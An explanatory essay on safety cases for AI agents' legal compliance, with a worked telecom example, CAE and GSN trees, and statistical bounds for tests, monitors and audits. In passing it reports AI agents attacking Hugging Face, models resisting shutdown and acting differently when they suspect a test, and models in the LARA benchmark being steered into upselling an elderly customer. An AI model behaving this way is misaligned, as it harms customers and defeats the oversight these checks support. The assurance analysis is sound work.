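# Combining tests, runtime monitors and audits in a safety case for the lawful conduct of AI agents

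## Safety cases and the three layers of evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies that build or run nuclear plants, railways and aircraft write safety cases to show a regulator that they have reduced the risks enough. Since 2024, AI developers and government institutes have begun to use them for advanced AI systems.

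The method also suits a claim about the law. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions in other software, and some of those actions can breach consumer law or data protection law. A company that says its agent obeys the law is making a lawfulness claim, which is a claim that the agent stays within named legal duties at a stated rate and confidence. Most of the evidence for it comes from tests before deployment, monitors during operation and audits afterwards. Each of the three misses some violations. The hard part is working out how many remain with all three in place, which depends heavily on whether they miss the same ones.

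### Origins in hazardous industries

The British nuclear industry adopted the first formal safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Car makers, healthcare providers and those responsible for high-rise buildings later took up the practice. The "structured safety case" of the 1970s had to include an argument explaining how the design, the checks and the tests together made the system safe (Bloomfield and Rushby, *Assurance 2.0*, 2020). In the 1990s engineers began to structure the argument itself as claims supported by evidence, and the two notations in use today date from that period.

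Engineers needed an argument because testing alone could not show that a system met the failure rates regulators wanted. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses the example of commercial aircraft, where a catastrophic failure may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If all we know about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failing, the chance that it will survive the same number again is only about 50%. Testing to the aviation standard would therefore take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years, and more than a century even with a thousand copies running side by side.

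Aircraft still get certified because the design and the way the software was built also give engineers grounds to believe that it contains few or no critical faults. If they are 95% confident of this, a failure-free test supports a prediction of failure-free operation for about ten times as long as the test. The safety case sets out these grounds so that others can challenge them.

A lawfulness claim usually concerns much higher rates, perhaps one violation in a thousand runs of an agent, which a company can estimate by counting violations in trials. The safety case still needs an argument that the trials resemble live use, because the count is evidence about live use only if they do.

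### Adoption by AI developers

Before 2024, researchers had called on AI developers to provide evidence of safety without specifying what form it should take. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, proposed to fill this gap with a method from established industries. In a safety case, as they define it, the developer argues that the probability of a catastrophe during a set period of deployment is below a threshold, such as 0.1%. The developer can argue that the system is unable to cause the harm, that control measures would stop it, that the system can be trusted to behave, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. *Safety Cases* focuses on catastrophes but notes that others could apply the term to harms such as bias.

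*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and proposed safety cases as one way to do this. That year, the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) made safety cases a research programme. Anthropic adopted the institute's definition of a safety case and added that the argument should ideally end with a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

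Safety engineers have some reservations about how AI developers write safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that developers tend to write the case after the system is built and to rest it on their failure to find anything wrong. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that testing is one step among many. The objection applies with some force to claims that an agent acts lawfully, since tests, monitors and audits all examine behaviour. A company can partly meet it through design, for instance by giving the agent no access to functions it does not need.

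The most recent statement from a leading developer is OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

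The guidelines also cover how people inside the company should challenge such a case. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. A colleague who did not draft the case writes a dissenting report, the training team has to answer it, and each senior reviewer can veto the training run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the case holds. If a newly found problem might invalidate the case, a plan for pausing the affected training takes effect.

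By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. However, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not deployment, so a company that deploys a finished agent to its customers has to build its own safety case.

### A customer-account agent

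A hypothetical European telecom company uses an agent to handle customer accounts. The agent answers questions about bills, changes tariffs, grants credits and renews contracts. A run is one episode of its work, from request to finish, and the agent completes 1,000,000 runs a year. All the figures for this company are illustrative.

The company has three sets of checks:

- Before release, it puts the agent through 3,000 test scenarios, which its staff wrote by varying 300 templates.
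- In operation, a runtime monitor, which is software that observes the agent's actions as they occur, checks every action.
- Once a year, auditors review 2,000 runs, which they draw at random from those that the monitor did not flag.

### One fragment in two notations

Claims–arguments–evidence (CAE) and goal structuring notation (GSN) are two ways of drawing the same kind of tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The British firm Adelard developed CAE. Its *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as a statement that a reader can assess as true or false, an argument as a description of the approach that connects a claim to its support, and evidence as a reference to a document such as a test report. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines GSN, in which claims are called goals, arguments are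 called strategies, and evidence is called a solution. GSN also has separate symbols for context, which specifies terms and operating conditions, and for assumptions, which Adelard describes as propositions that have no support within the argument.

Here is a small piece of the telecom company's case, with the role of each statement in both notations.

| Statement | CAE | GSN |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot change a contract without the customer's recorded consent. | Claim | Goal |
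| Consider every route by which the agent can reach a contract. | Argument | Strategy |
| The billing interface is the only route. | Sub-claim | Sub-goal |
| List of the agent's access rights | Evidence | Solution |
| The monitor refuses any change at the billing interface if the customer's file holds no consent. | Sub-claim | Sub-goal |
| Report on trials of the monitor | Evidence | Solution |
| "Recorded consent" means an entry that shows the offer and the customer's answer. | Note within the claim | Context |
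| Only customers can create such an entry. | Claim marked as an assumption | Assumption |

Laying out the argument like this makes its weak places easier to find. For example, if the agent can write to the customer's file, it can create the consent entry itself, and the monitor will let the change through. A stated reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence is called a defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby want people who build safety cases to search for defeaters as systematically as engineers search for hazards. Here the company would have to check who has write access, and either support the assumption with evidence or change the system.

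The trial report is a second weak point. It can show that the monitor refused every improper change in the trials, but the sub-claim covers any change. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a step inductive, because the support makes the claim likely but doesn't guarantee it. One remedy is to make a weaker, numerical claim, such as the example in their October 2024 technical note that a system's probability of failure on demand is below one in 10,000. Breaking a whole lawfulness claim into parts with such numbers takes more work than the fragment suggests.

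Practitioners disagree about how much of the argument the author must write out. Feakins and colleagues criticise an AI safety case written in CAE for attaching evidence to a claim with no argument in between. Adelard recommends including an argument but treats it as optional where the intended readers will find the connection obvious. For an agent's legal conduct, always writing out the argument seems wiser, since a lawyer and an engineer will rarely find the same connections obvious.

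### A measurement, a barrier and a sample

Testing, monitoring and auditing do not work as a series of barriers that each stop a share of whatever got past the last. Developers often describe their safeguards as layers, which can suggest that they do. OpenAI, for example, writes that if one of its layers fails, others help to prevent harm, limit the consequences or raise an alert. That is a fair account of what a developer hopes for.

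In testing, the company places its agent in invented situations and counts how often it breaks the law. Testing reduces violations in live use only when engineers repair the faults it reveals. After a repair they need a new count, because the old one describes the agent before the repair. The telecom company's 3,000 scenarios contain, on average, ten variants of each template. Variants of one template resemble each other, so the 3,000 scenarios carry less information than 3,000 unrelated situations would.

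A runtime monitor is a gate if it can block an action before the action is executed. The telecom company's monitor works as a gate for contract changes, and it is the only one of the company's three checks that can prevent a violation in a live run. A monitor that only raises an alarm prevents a violation if somebody responds in time; otherwise it records what went wrong.

An audit checks a sample of past runs for violations. The findings let the company compensate customers, repair the agent and estimate how much the monitor misses. To make that estimate, the auditors sample from unflagged runs. But 2,000 runs are about 0.2% of the year's total. If the monitor misses 500 runs containing a violation in a year, the sample will contain about one of them, so even auditors who never make a mistake would leave about 499 undetected.

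The three checks improve one another. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that was released to a limited group of OpenAI staff. The model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, then restored limited access. Observing the model in use improved both the tests and the monitoring, but only after the failures had occurred.

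### Miss rates, residual risk and upper bounds

A check's miss rate is the share of violations it fails to catch, and its sensitivity is the share it catches. If engineers stage 100 violations and a monitor catches 90, its miss rate is 10% and its sensitivity is 90%. These rates may differ for real violations, which may be easier or harder to spot than staged ones.

An audit's miss rate depends on which violations are counted. Auditors who recognise 80% of the violations in the runs they read have a miss rate of 20% on those runs. But they read only 0.2% of the unflagged runs, so they find about 0.16% of all the violations that the monitor let through, and their miss rate for the whole year is above 99.8%.

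The joint miss rate is the share of violations that every check in a set fails to catch. Suppose 100 staged runs each contain one violation, and the auditors read all of them and miss 20 violations, while the monitor misses 10. If 6 violations escape both, the joint miss rate is 6%. Multiplying the separate rates gives 2%, which would be right only if the two checks failed independently.

Residual violation risk is the rate of violations that still occur with all preventive measures in place, whether or not anyone later finds them. If the telecom agent attempts a violation in 0.5% of its runs and the monitor stops 90% of those attempts, the residual violation risk is 0.05%, or 500 runs a year. The audit finds violations only after they have occurred, so it cannot reduce that year's figure, though it can reduce the next year's if the company acts on the findings.

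Nobody can observe any of these rates directly. The company has a count from a limited number of runs, from which a statistician can calculate an upper bound at 95% confidence. Over many repetitions, the method used to calculate this bound gives a figure at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. The 95% describes the reliability of the method, not an engineer's 95% belief that a system is free of faults.

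If 1,000 independent runs contain no violation, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 0.3%. An agent that broke the law in 0.3% of its runs would complete 1,000 runs without a violation only about 5% of the time, since 0.997 to the power of 1,000 is roughly 0.05. Across the telecom company's 1,000,000 runs a year, the test result is compatible with up to about 3,000 violations.

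## Stating a lawfulness claim and breaking it down

"The agent obeys the law" won't work as the main claim of a safety case, because nobody can assess it as true or false. A reader would have to know which laws the claim covers, how the company interprets them, and whether an agent that makes one mistake in a million runs still counts as obeying the law. If such an agent doesn't count, a single violation refutes the claim, and no number of clean runs can establish it.

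The company has to replace this sentence with a narrower claim that evidence could support. British legislators had a similar problem when they decided which vehicles may drive themselves, and their solution is a useful model.

### Driving "legally" under the Automated Vehicles Act

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary can authorise a vehicle to drive itself only if it can do so "safely and legally". A vehicle travels legally if it does so "with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". Whether it meets this standard depends on where and when its maker intends it to drive. The government's notes on the Act, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), give the example of a vehicle that can drive itself only on a motorway in daylight.

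Parliament had written traffic offences for human drivers, so it had to define what counts as an infraction by a vehicle. Under section 44 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle commits an infraction if it does anything that would be an offence, or would make somebody liable to a penalty charge, if an individual were in control of it. Anyone applying this test must assume that nothing can be proved about that individual's state of mind. On a natural reading, the definition covers speeding, which requires no guilty mind, but excludes offences that depend on proof of intent.

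Parliament did not put a number on "acceptably low". The government considered a numerical safety target in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) and decided against one. Britain has no self-driving vehicles operating at scale, and officials thought early deployments would be too small to give statistically significant results. Collision figures would also arrive too late to inform the decision on authorisation. A telecom company whose agent completes a million runs a year is in a much better position to set a figure.

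The transport secretary may vary, suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation after even a single infraction, without the responsible company's agreement. The Act therefore tolerates some level of risk at the outset, but every infraction can still have consequences.

Companies will have to argue their case in writing. According to the government's policy notes on the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, safety assurance relies heavily on information from the companies, including their safety cases, and the Act makes it a crime to misrepresent or withhold safety-relevant information. Draft United Nations rules would also require a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence. Section 44 was still not in force in July 2026, and full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027, according to the law firm CMS in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

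### Rewriting the claim for the telecom company

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when their users ask for them. They think the case for requiring such "law-following AIs" is strongest in government, where immunity rules often protect officials from being held to account afterwards.

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey the wider field of legal alignment, which is research on building legal rules and reasoning into AI systems. They list choices to be made: which jurisdiction and areas of law the system should follow, how to interpret the rules, and whether to specify compliance as a probability or seek a formal guarantee. They describe legal compliance as a lower bound, so an agent that meets it could still treat customers badly.

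For the telecom company, suppose the choices are as follows. The figures are illustrative, like all the others for this company.

- **Duties:** the five in the table below.
- **Jurisdiction:** the law in force in Ireland, including EU law.
- **Deployment:** one version of the agent, with a fixed set of tools, serving residential customers by chat.
- **Unit of counting:** a run that contains at least one violation.
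- **Tolerated rate:** 0.1%, or 1,000 runs in a million.
- **Confidence:** 95%.

The claim now reads: "In this deployment, at most 0.1% of runs breach any of the five listed duties under Irish law, as the company's lawyers interpret them, with 95% confidence." This is weaker than "the agent obeys the law", but a reader can say what evidence would count against it.

Counting runs can hide how many violations a run contains and how many people it affects. A run in which the agent misleads one customer three times counts once, as does a run in which it sends an unlawful advertisement to 10,000 people. If the company gave its agent a tool for mass mailings, it would need to count the customers affected as well as the runs.

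The claim also has to specify whose duty the agent breaches. Kolt and colleagues note that AI systems are not currently legal actors with their own duties, while O'Keefe and colleagues want legislators to impose duties on them directly. The company can count breaches before this is settled by asking whether the agent's conduct would put the company in breach, much as Parliament asked what an individual driver would have been liable for.

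| Duty | Form | Tolerated runs per million |
|---|---|---|
| Do not use a customer's data for marketing after the customer objects. | Prohibition | 20 |
| Do not change a contract without the customer's recorded consent. | Prohibition | 20 |
| Do not disclose a customer's data to people who have no right to it. | Prohibition with exceptions | 10 |
| Do not mislead customers or leave out what they need to know for a decision. | Open standard | 800 |
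| Pass on every request to cancel a contract or delete data. | Duty to act | 150 |

Separate allowances prevent the company from offsetting serious violations against trivial ones. If the claim set only a total limit of 1,000 violations, the company could disclose the data of 900 customers and still meet it. O'Keefe and colleagues make the general point that it matters far more for an agent to refrain from murder than from jaywalking.

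### Building the tree in CAE

The company's top-level claim is that the agent's conduct in this deployment is acceptably lawful. Three sub-claims support it: the list contains every duty that the agent could realistically breach, the tolerated rates are justified, and the agent stays within them. Arguing only the third is not enough, because an agent could stay within all five tolerated rates while breaching a sixth duty that nobody had listed. Developers will be tempted to do so anyway, because tests and monitors address only that sub-claim.

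To argue that the list is complete, the company's lawyers can take each of the agent's tools in turn and ask whom it could affect and what the company owes those people. A second team does the same without seeing the first list. Complaints, regulators' decisions and audit findings can also reveal missing duties, provided that auditors record violations of duties that are not on the list. None of this proves that the list is complete, and the company should say so in its argument. If the second team finds a duty that the first overlooked, there is reason to suspect that both have overlooked others.

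The next step is to split the claim about rates into one claim for each duty. A run breaches the list only if it breaches at least one duty, so the share of runs with a violation cannot exceed the sum of the shares for the five duties, even if violations tend to occur in the same runs. If the bound for each duty has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that any of the five is wrong is at most 5%, so the company needs 99% confidence for each duty to guarantee 95% overall.

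The company then divides each duty by layer. For example, the prohibition on marketing after an objection has an allowance of 20 violations per million runs. Testing supports a claim about how often the agent attempts this violation, and trials of the gate support a claim about what share of attempts it misses. If the agent attempts the violation in at most 1,000 runs per million and the gate misses at most 2% of those attempts, the violation occurs in at most 20 runs per million. The 2% has to hold for attempts in live use as well as staged ones, so a further sub-claim is that the tests and trials resemble live use, and the audit provides evidence for it.

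Splitting the claim by layer raises the evidence the company needs, because both figures have to hold at once. To have 99% confidence in their product, the company needs about 99.5% confidence in each. That takes about 5,300 independent test runs with no attempts and about 260 staged attempts with no misses. The company has only 3,000 scenarios, many of them variants of each other. Without the gate, however, it would need about 230,000 clean runs to support the same allowance.

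All of these claims depend on assumptions about the company's records and software. The log has to contain every action the agent takes, including actions that fail halfway. The tools have to do what their documentation describes, so that an entry reading "offer sent" means the offer went to the customer named in it. A customer's objection has to reach the file before the next message goes out. In CAE, the company marks these last three claims as assumptions. A good reviewer would ask whether some of them need evidence, especially if the agent itself can write to the log.

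### The same tree in GSN

In GSN, the company labels goals G, strategies S, context C, assumptions A and solutions Sn. Indentation here replaces the arrows of the diagram.

```
G1  The agent's conduct in this deployment is acceptably lawful
    C1  One version of the agent; residential customers in Ireland; chat
    S1  Argue from the list of duties, the tolerated rates and the actual rates
    G2  The list contains every duty the agent could realistically breach
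        Sn1  Two separate legal reviews of the agent's tools
    G3  The tolerated rates are justified
        (undeveloped)
    G4  At most 1,000 runs per million breach a listed duty
        C2  The lawyers' reading of the five duties, with its date
        A1  The log contains every action the agent takes
        A2  The tools work as documented
        S2  Argue over each duty and add the rates
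        G5  Marketing after an objection: at most 20 runs per million
            S3  Argue over the layers
            G6  The agent attempts it in at most 1,000 runs per million
                Sn2  Test report
            G7  The gate misses at most 2% of attempts
                Sn3  Report on trials of the gate
            G8  The tests and trials resemble live use
                Sn4  Audit report
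        G9 to G12  The other four duties
            (undeveloped)
```

"Undeveloped" is GSN's term for an element that the author has not yet supported. Before the first annual audit, G8 would be undeveloped too, and the company would be relying on its engineers' judgement that the tests are realistic. The section "How much confidence the whole argument earns" covers how far such a gap lowers confidence in the whole tree.

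C2 gives the legal reading as context. This is suitable only where lawyers agree on the reading, because reviewers rarely challenge context. Suppose the company's lawyers decide that a cheaper tariff offered to a departing customer is not marketing. If the company puts that decision in a context node, it can remove hundreds of violations from the count without any argument to support the decision. A disputed reading should be a separate goal, with the legal opinion as its solution and the opposing view as a defeater.

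### Why duties are harder to specify than engineering requirements

Few legal duties can be checked the way an engineer checks that a valve closes within two seconds, by a measurement that a second engineer with the same equipment could repeat with the same result. Some duties contain words such as "reasonable" or "fair" that people apply differently to the same facts. Others are clear apart from their exceptions. For example, the agent must not disclose a customer's bill to a stranger, but it may disclose it to the customer's daughter if she manages the account with her father's authority. A monitor that lacks access to the authorisation will block lawful disclosures, and one that accepts the daughter's word that she is authorised will allow some unlawful ones.

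Duties to act cause a different problem, because a failure to act leaves nothing for a monitor to intercept. A customer who writes "and please delete my old address" in the middle of a question about a bill has made a request under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), to which the company must normally respond within a month. If the agent answers only the question about the bill, every action in the log is lawful, and the deadline passes long after the run has ended. Unless the company keeps a record of its outstanding obligations, it may never notice that it missed the request.

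Many offences also require knowledge or intent. Kolt and colleagues warn that concepts such as intent are not necessarily appropriate for AI systems. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) describes two views, discussed at the workshop in Cambridge, of what it could mean for an agent to have a mental state in the legal sense. One is that a court should look for the state the agent actually has, and the other is that it should ascribe whatever state best explains the agent's behaviour. Participants divided evenly between the two for humans, but most preferred some form of the second for AI systems.

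A safety case doesn't have to settle this. Parliament's solution for vehicles leaves out offences that depend on proof of a mental state. The telecom company can instead assume the mental element is always present and count every false statement about a price, whether or not the agent "knew" it was false. This is stricter than the law, but overcounting violations is safer than undercounting them.

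Whether conduct is lawful can depend on the jurisdiction. EU telecom law limits the commitment period in consumer contracts to 24 months but lets member states set a shorter limit, so a renewal that is lawful in one country may be unlawful in another. According to Kolt and colleagues, the applicable law might depend on where the system operates, where its servers are, where the developer or deployer is based, and where the people affected live. The telecom company has avoided most of this difficulty by limiting its claim to residential customers in Ireland. If it starts serving customers in another country, it will need a new legal reading and probably new tests.

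Court rulings can also change the number of violations after the event. When the EU Court of Justice interprets a rule, its interpretation normally applies from the date the rule took effect, so runs that the company recorded as lawful may turn out to have been violations. The company should record the date of its legal interpretation and keep logs detailed enough to recount violations. Legislation can change too. According to *Commentary on provisions of Act*, the British government could require a self-driving feature to be able to continue operating legally when traffic laws change.

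O'Keefe and colleagues note that an agent that relies on its own reading of unclear law may reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would decide, though some rules, particularly those that bind governments, hardly ever reach a court. The prediction would also have to exclude illegitimate influences, such as a judge's willingness to take bribes, because they have no bearing on whether the agent's action is lawful. The company's lawyers face the same task when they write the legal reading, and it is better for them to ask what an Irish court would probably decide than what they could defend.

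### A clear prohibition and an open standard

Under Article 21 of the GDPR, a company must stop using a person's data for direct marketing once that person objects. The telecom company can have software check whether the agent sent an offer to a customer whose file contained an objection. The gate can run this check before each message, and the company can run it over the logs of all 1,000,000 runs, so it doesn't have to rely on a sample for this part of the duty.

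Even here, the query does not cover the whole duty. A customer may object in the chat by writing "stop trying to sell me things", and if the agent fails to record the objection, the query will miss it. The lawyers also have to decide whether the agent may mention a cheaper tariff when a customer who has objected asks for one. They might reasonably conclude that answering the question is not the kind of marketing the customer objected to. Once the company has made these decisions and written them down, different reviewers should reach the same verdict on nearly every run.

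The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive contains an open standard. A company breaches it by omitting material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, if the omission is likely to change that decision. Suppose the agent offers a customer a tariff that costs €5 less a month, and the customer accepts. The new tariff starts another 24-month commitment, which the agent mentioned only in a linked document. Whether this is a misleading omission depends on how prominent the link was and what else the agent wrote. The company can't settle the question with a customer survey, because the directive's preamble describes the average consumer test as "not a statistical test" and national courts must use their own judgement.

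The company can measure how much its reviewers disagree. Suppose two lawyers each read the same 200 renewals. One considers 6 misleading and the other 10, including 4 that both consider misleading. The number of violations is then 4 if both lawyers have to agree and 12 if either is enough, which is 2% or 6% of renewals. If the agent handles 20,000 renewals a year, that comes to 400 or 1,200 violations, before any allowance for sampling error. The company tolerates 800, so it meets its claim if both lawyers have to agree and fails if either is enough. Reading more renewals will not remove the disagreement.

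The company could respond with a rule stricter than the standard, requiring the agent to state the price, the commitment period and the end date in the chat before the customer accepts. Software can check this, and the rule removes the most likely cause of dispute. The rule doesn't replace the standard, because an agent could state all three and still mislead the customer about something else. The safety case would need one claim that the agent follows the rule and another about the violations that remain possible when it does.

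Language models may help with the remaining judgements. Lawfare describes research in which models judged whether somebody had been negligent in not taking a precaution. Like human jurors, the models gave more weight to how common the precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness. In other experiments, models and people differed, sometimes depending on the model. A company that uses a model as a reviewer should therefore compare the model's verdicts with lawyers' verdicts on the same runs, separately for each duty.

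### Whether any rate of violations is acceptable

Many lawyers will object to the tolerated rate. The GDPR does not allow 20 unlawful marketing messages per million conversations. In a 2015 case about the Hungarian cable company UPC, the EU Court of Justice held that giving wrong information to a single customer could be a misleading commercial practice. A document in which a company plans for up to 1,000 violations a year could also look like an admission that the company expects to break the law and has decided to go ahead.

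The objection is right about liability, but it doesn't offer a claim that the company could support instead, because no finite number of tests can show that a rate is zero. A formal guarantee is possible for some software. For instance, the company could prove that the gate refuses every offer to a customer with a recorded objection, but the proof would assume that the record is correct. A tolerated rate defines when the evidence is good enough to operate the agent. The company still owes a remedy to every customer it wrongs, just as a self-driving vehicle's authorisation doesn't excuse its infractions.

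O'Keefe and colleagues also reject perfect compliance as a requirement, for different reasons. They ask when an agent should be able to take an action it predicts may be unlawful, and answer that it is "probably not 'never'", at least for some laws. It can be hard to predict how a law applies to particular facts, and they think some disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to develop. The workshop participants connected this with perfect enforcement, which people often resent even for laws they support, such as traffic laws. Software that complies automatically could also apply rules more strictly than legislators ever intended.

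These arguments are of little use to the telecom company. They concern how strictly an agent should follow rules whose drafters expected some leniency, or whose meaning is uncertain. They don't justify disclosing a customer's data by mistake, and it would be hard to argue that the law develops when an agent misleads somebody about a contract. The better argument against pursuing zero violations above all else is that caution can cause violations too. An agent that refuses every doubtful request will mislead fewer people, but it will also fail to pass on some valid cancellations.

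The tolerated figure could be set by comparison with the company's human staff. For vehicle safety, the British government has proposed the standard of a careful and competent human driver, which is higher than that of the average driver. Some workshop participants doubted that a human baseline is right for AI, because an agent can and should outperform people at many tasks. The proceedings cite a proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis under which an AI behaves unreasonably if it causes injury more often than all actors, human and AI, who engage in the same type of conduct.

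Diamantis's proposal concerns negligence, but the telecom company could apply the idea to its allowance of 800 misleading runs per million. Suppose human staff across the industry mislead customers in 3,000 of every million conversations, and other companies' agents do so in 500. While people handle 80% of conversations, the combined rate is 2,500 per million, well above the company's allowance. Once people handle only 10%, the combined rate falls to 750, and the same allowance is too high. A company that justified its tolerated rate by comparison with other companies would have to revise it as those companies' agents improved.

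## What testing before deployment can bound

Suppose the telecom company runs its agent through all 3,000 test scenarios and finds no violations. The agent might never break the law, or it might break it rarely enough to pass them all by luck. A calculation shows how high its true violation rate could be.

### The bound from a clean test

Call the true rate p. If the runs are independent, so that the outcome of one gives no information about the others, the agent has a probability of (1 − p)^n of completing n runs without a violation. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

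```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

An agent with a violation rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all n test runs without attempting a violation. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n when n is large. For 3,000 runs it is 0.1%, equivalent to 1,000 attempted violations in a year of 1,000,000 runs. The bound applies to attempts because the test examines the agent on its own, and in live use the gate would stop some of them.

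If the agent commits a violation in the test, the company can still calculate a bound, but it is higher, at about 4.7/n after one violation and 6.3/n after two. One violation in 3,000 runs gives a bound of 0.16%.

A company that requires a test with no violations will also reject many agents that are good enough. An agent with a true violation rate of 0.05%, half the bound, would complete 3,000 runs without a violation only about 22% of the time.

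### Ten variants of one template

The company's 3,000 scenarios are not independent, because they are variants of 300 templates. In the worst case, all ten variants of a template have the same outcome, so the company effectively has only 300 trials. The bound is then 1%, or up to 10,000 attempted violations a year.

The correct bound probably lies between 0.1% and 1%. Survey statisticians handle similar cases by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within groups. With ten variants per template and a correlation of 0.2, the 3,000 scenarios would be equivalent to about 1,070 independent ones, and the bound would be roughly 0.28%. However, the company can't estimate the correlation from a test that found no violations, because there is no evidence of whether violations cluster.

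The company can defend the 1% figure without knowing the correlation by picking one variant of each template at random and discarding the rest, which would still leave 300 clean runs. But it has to assume that the templates are independent of each other, which is doubtful if a few colleagues wrote them all from the same handbook.

The benchmark *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) gives agents harmless-looking office tasks and checks whether they break EU law. Its developers expanded 60 human-written prompts to 600. If an agent passed all 600, the upper bound on its violation rate would be 0.5% if all the prompts were independent, but about 5% if only the original 60 were independent. Repeating an identical scenario adds even less variety, because it shows only how much the agent's behaviour in that situation varies by chance.

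### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

The number of clean runs a company needs is inversely proportional to the rate it wants to establish. The table assumes independent runs, 95% confidence and a lawyer who reads each run in ten minutes.

| Rate to be established | Clean runs needed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 500 hours |
| 20 per million | 150,000 | 25,000 hours |
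| 10 per million | 300,000 | 50,000 hours |

The telecom company tolerates ten unlawful disclosures of customer data per million runs. Reading enough test runs to support that figure would take one lawyer about 30 years. Software could read them faster, but the company would still need 300,000 realistic situations that differ in legally relevant ways. If it then changed the underlying model, it would have to start again.

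Targeted scenarios can considerably reduce the number of test scenarios needed for some duties. The agent can breach the prohibition on marketing after an objection only when it deals with a customer who has objected. If such customers account for 5% of live runs, 95 of every 100 representative scenarios provide no evidence about this duty. The company's safety case allows at most 1,000 attempted violations per million runs, which is 2% of the 50,000 runs that involve these customers. If the company tests only with customers who have objected, it needs about 260 independent scenarios instead of 5,300 to support this limit at the required 99.5% confidence.

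The company could therefore gather enough evidence for this one duty, but only by devoting nearly all of its 300 templates to it. It also has to know that the true share of such customers is 5%, including those who first object in the chat. The method helps much less with the duty not to mislead customers, because the agent could mislead somebody in almost any conversation. The method also can't replace the gate, because the company would still need about 11,500 scenarios with objecting customers to show by testing alone that the agent sends at most 20 unlawful marketing messages per million runs.

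### What has to be true for the bound to apply

The calculation accounts only for bad luck in a random sample. It assumes the scenarios are drawn at random from live use, but the staff who invent them leave out situations that don't occur to them. Suppose 2% of live conversations are with people acting for a customer, such as a son closing his late father's account. If no template covers these conversations and the agent wrongly discloses data in 10% of them, it will commit 2,000 violations a year despite having passed every test.

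Drawing scenarios from recorded conversations with human staff would help, although customers may write differently to an agent. The company can exclude from its claim any kind of situation it can't test. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) does this for an agent that reviews alerts about possible financial crime. The profile describes the agent as reliable only for two types of alert about retail transactions, with read-only access to customer data and an analyst who approves every recommendation. An exclusion works only if the company also keeps those cases away from the agent, for example by passing bereaved relatives to a human.

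The scenarios must also give the agent an opportunity to breach each duty. If no simulated customer asks the company to delete data, the agent has no request to pass on, so all 3,000 runs will show no breach of that duty. The company should report the number of relevant scenarios for each duty as well as the total.

Someone then has to judge each run correctly. A reviewer who misses 20% of violations at random raises the bound by a quarter, from 3/n to 3.75/n. If the reviewer overlooks a whole class of violations, a clean result gives no bound for that class, however many runs the company adds. Some verdicts depend on facts that the log doesn't contain, such as whether a daughter has her father's authority to see his bill. Li, Chen and colleagues point out in *ContextLens* that researchers who use language models to assess privacy and safety usually assume the context is complete and clear,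 though in real cases it is often neither.

Even a perfect reviewer sees only how the agent behaves under test. *The Law of Stop* (2026) discusses experiments in which models resisted being shut down, and cautions that the models often suspect a test and that no real-world base rates exist. An agent that recognises a test might be more careful than usual, which would make the bound too low. It might instead take risks because it concludes that no real customer will suffer.

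Small differences between testing and live use can affect an agent's compliance even when it does not detect that it is being tested. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) varied the background given to a company's purchasing agent. Some versions included a press report about other firms' suppliers, and some said the agent "must" follow the law where others said "please". The paper found that such framing and context affect compliance. The telecom company should therefore test its agent with the same instructions, tools and customer files it will have in live use.

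### Legal-compliance tests in 2026

Several groups have tested whether agents obey particular laws. Aithos, a foundation that studies AI decision-making, launched a test called LARA in May 2026. LARA has ten scenarios, four based on principles of the GDPR and six on provisions of the EU's AI Act. In each, the agent works at a simulated company, has tools such as email and customer records, and is given instructions it can't carry out without breaking the law. A second AI system plays the user, simulates the tools' responses and steers the conversation towards the violation. It can also read the agent's internal reasoning to find ways around the agent's resistance.

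Three AI judges then compare the conversation with the text of the law, and human experts, including lawyers, review the verdicts. In more than 3,000 runs with twelve models, average compliance ranged from 7% to 54%. Every model tried to sell an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and every model assessed employees' emotional state when a manager asked.

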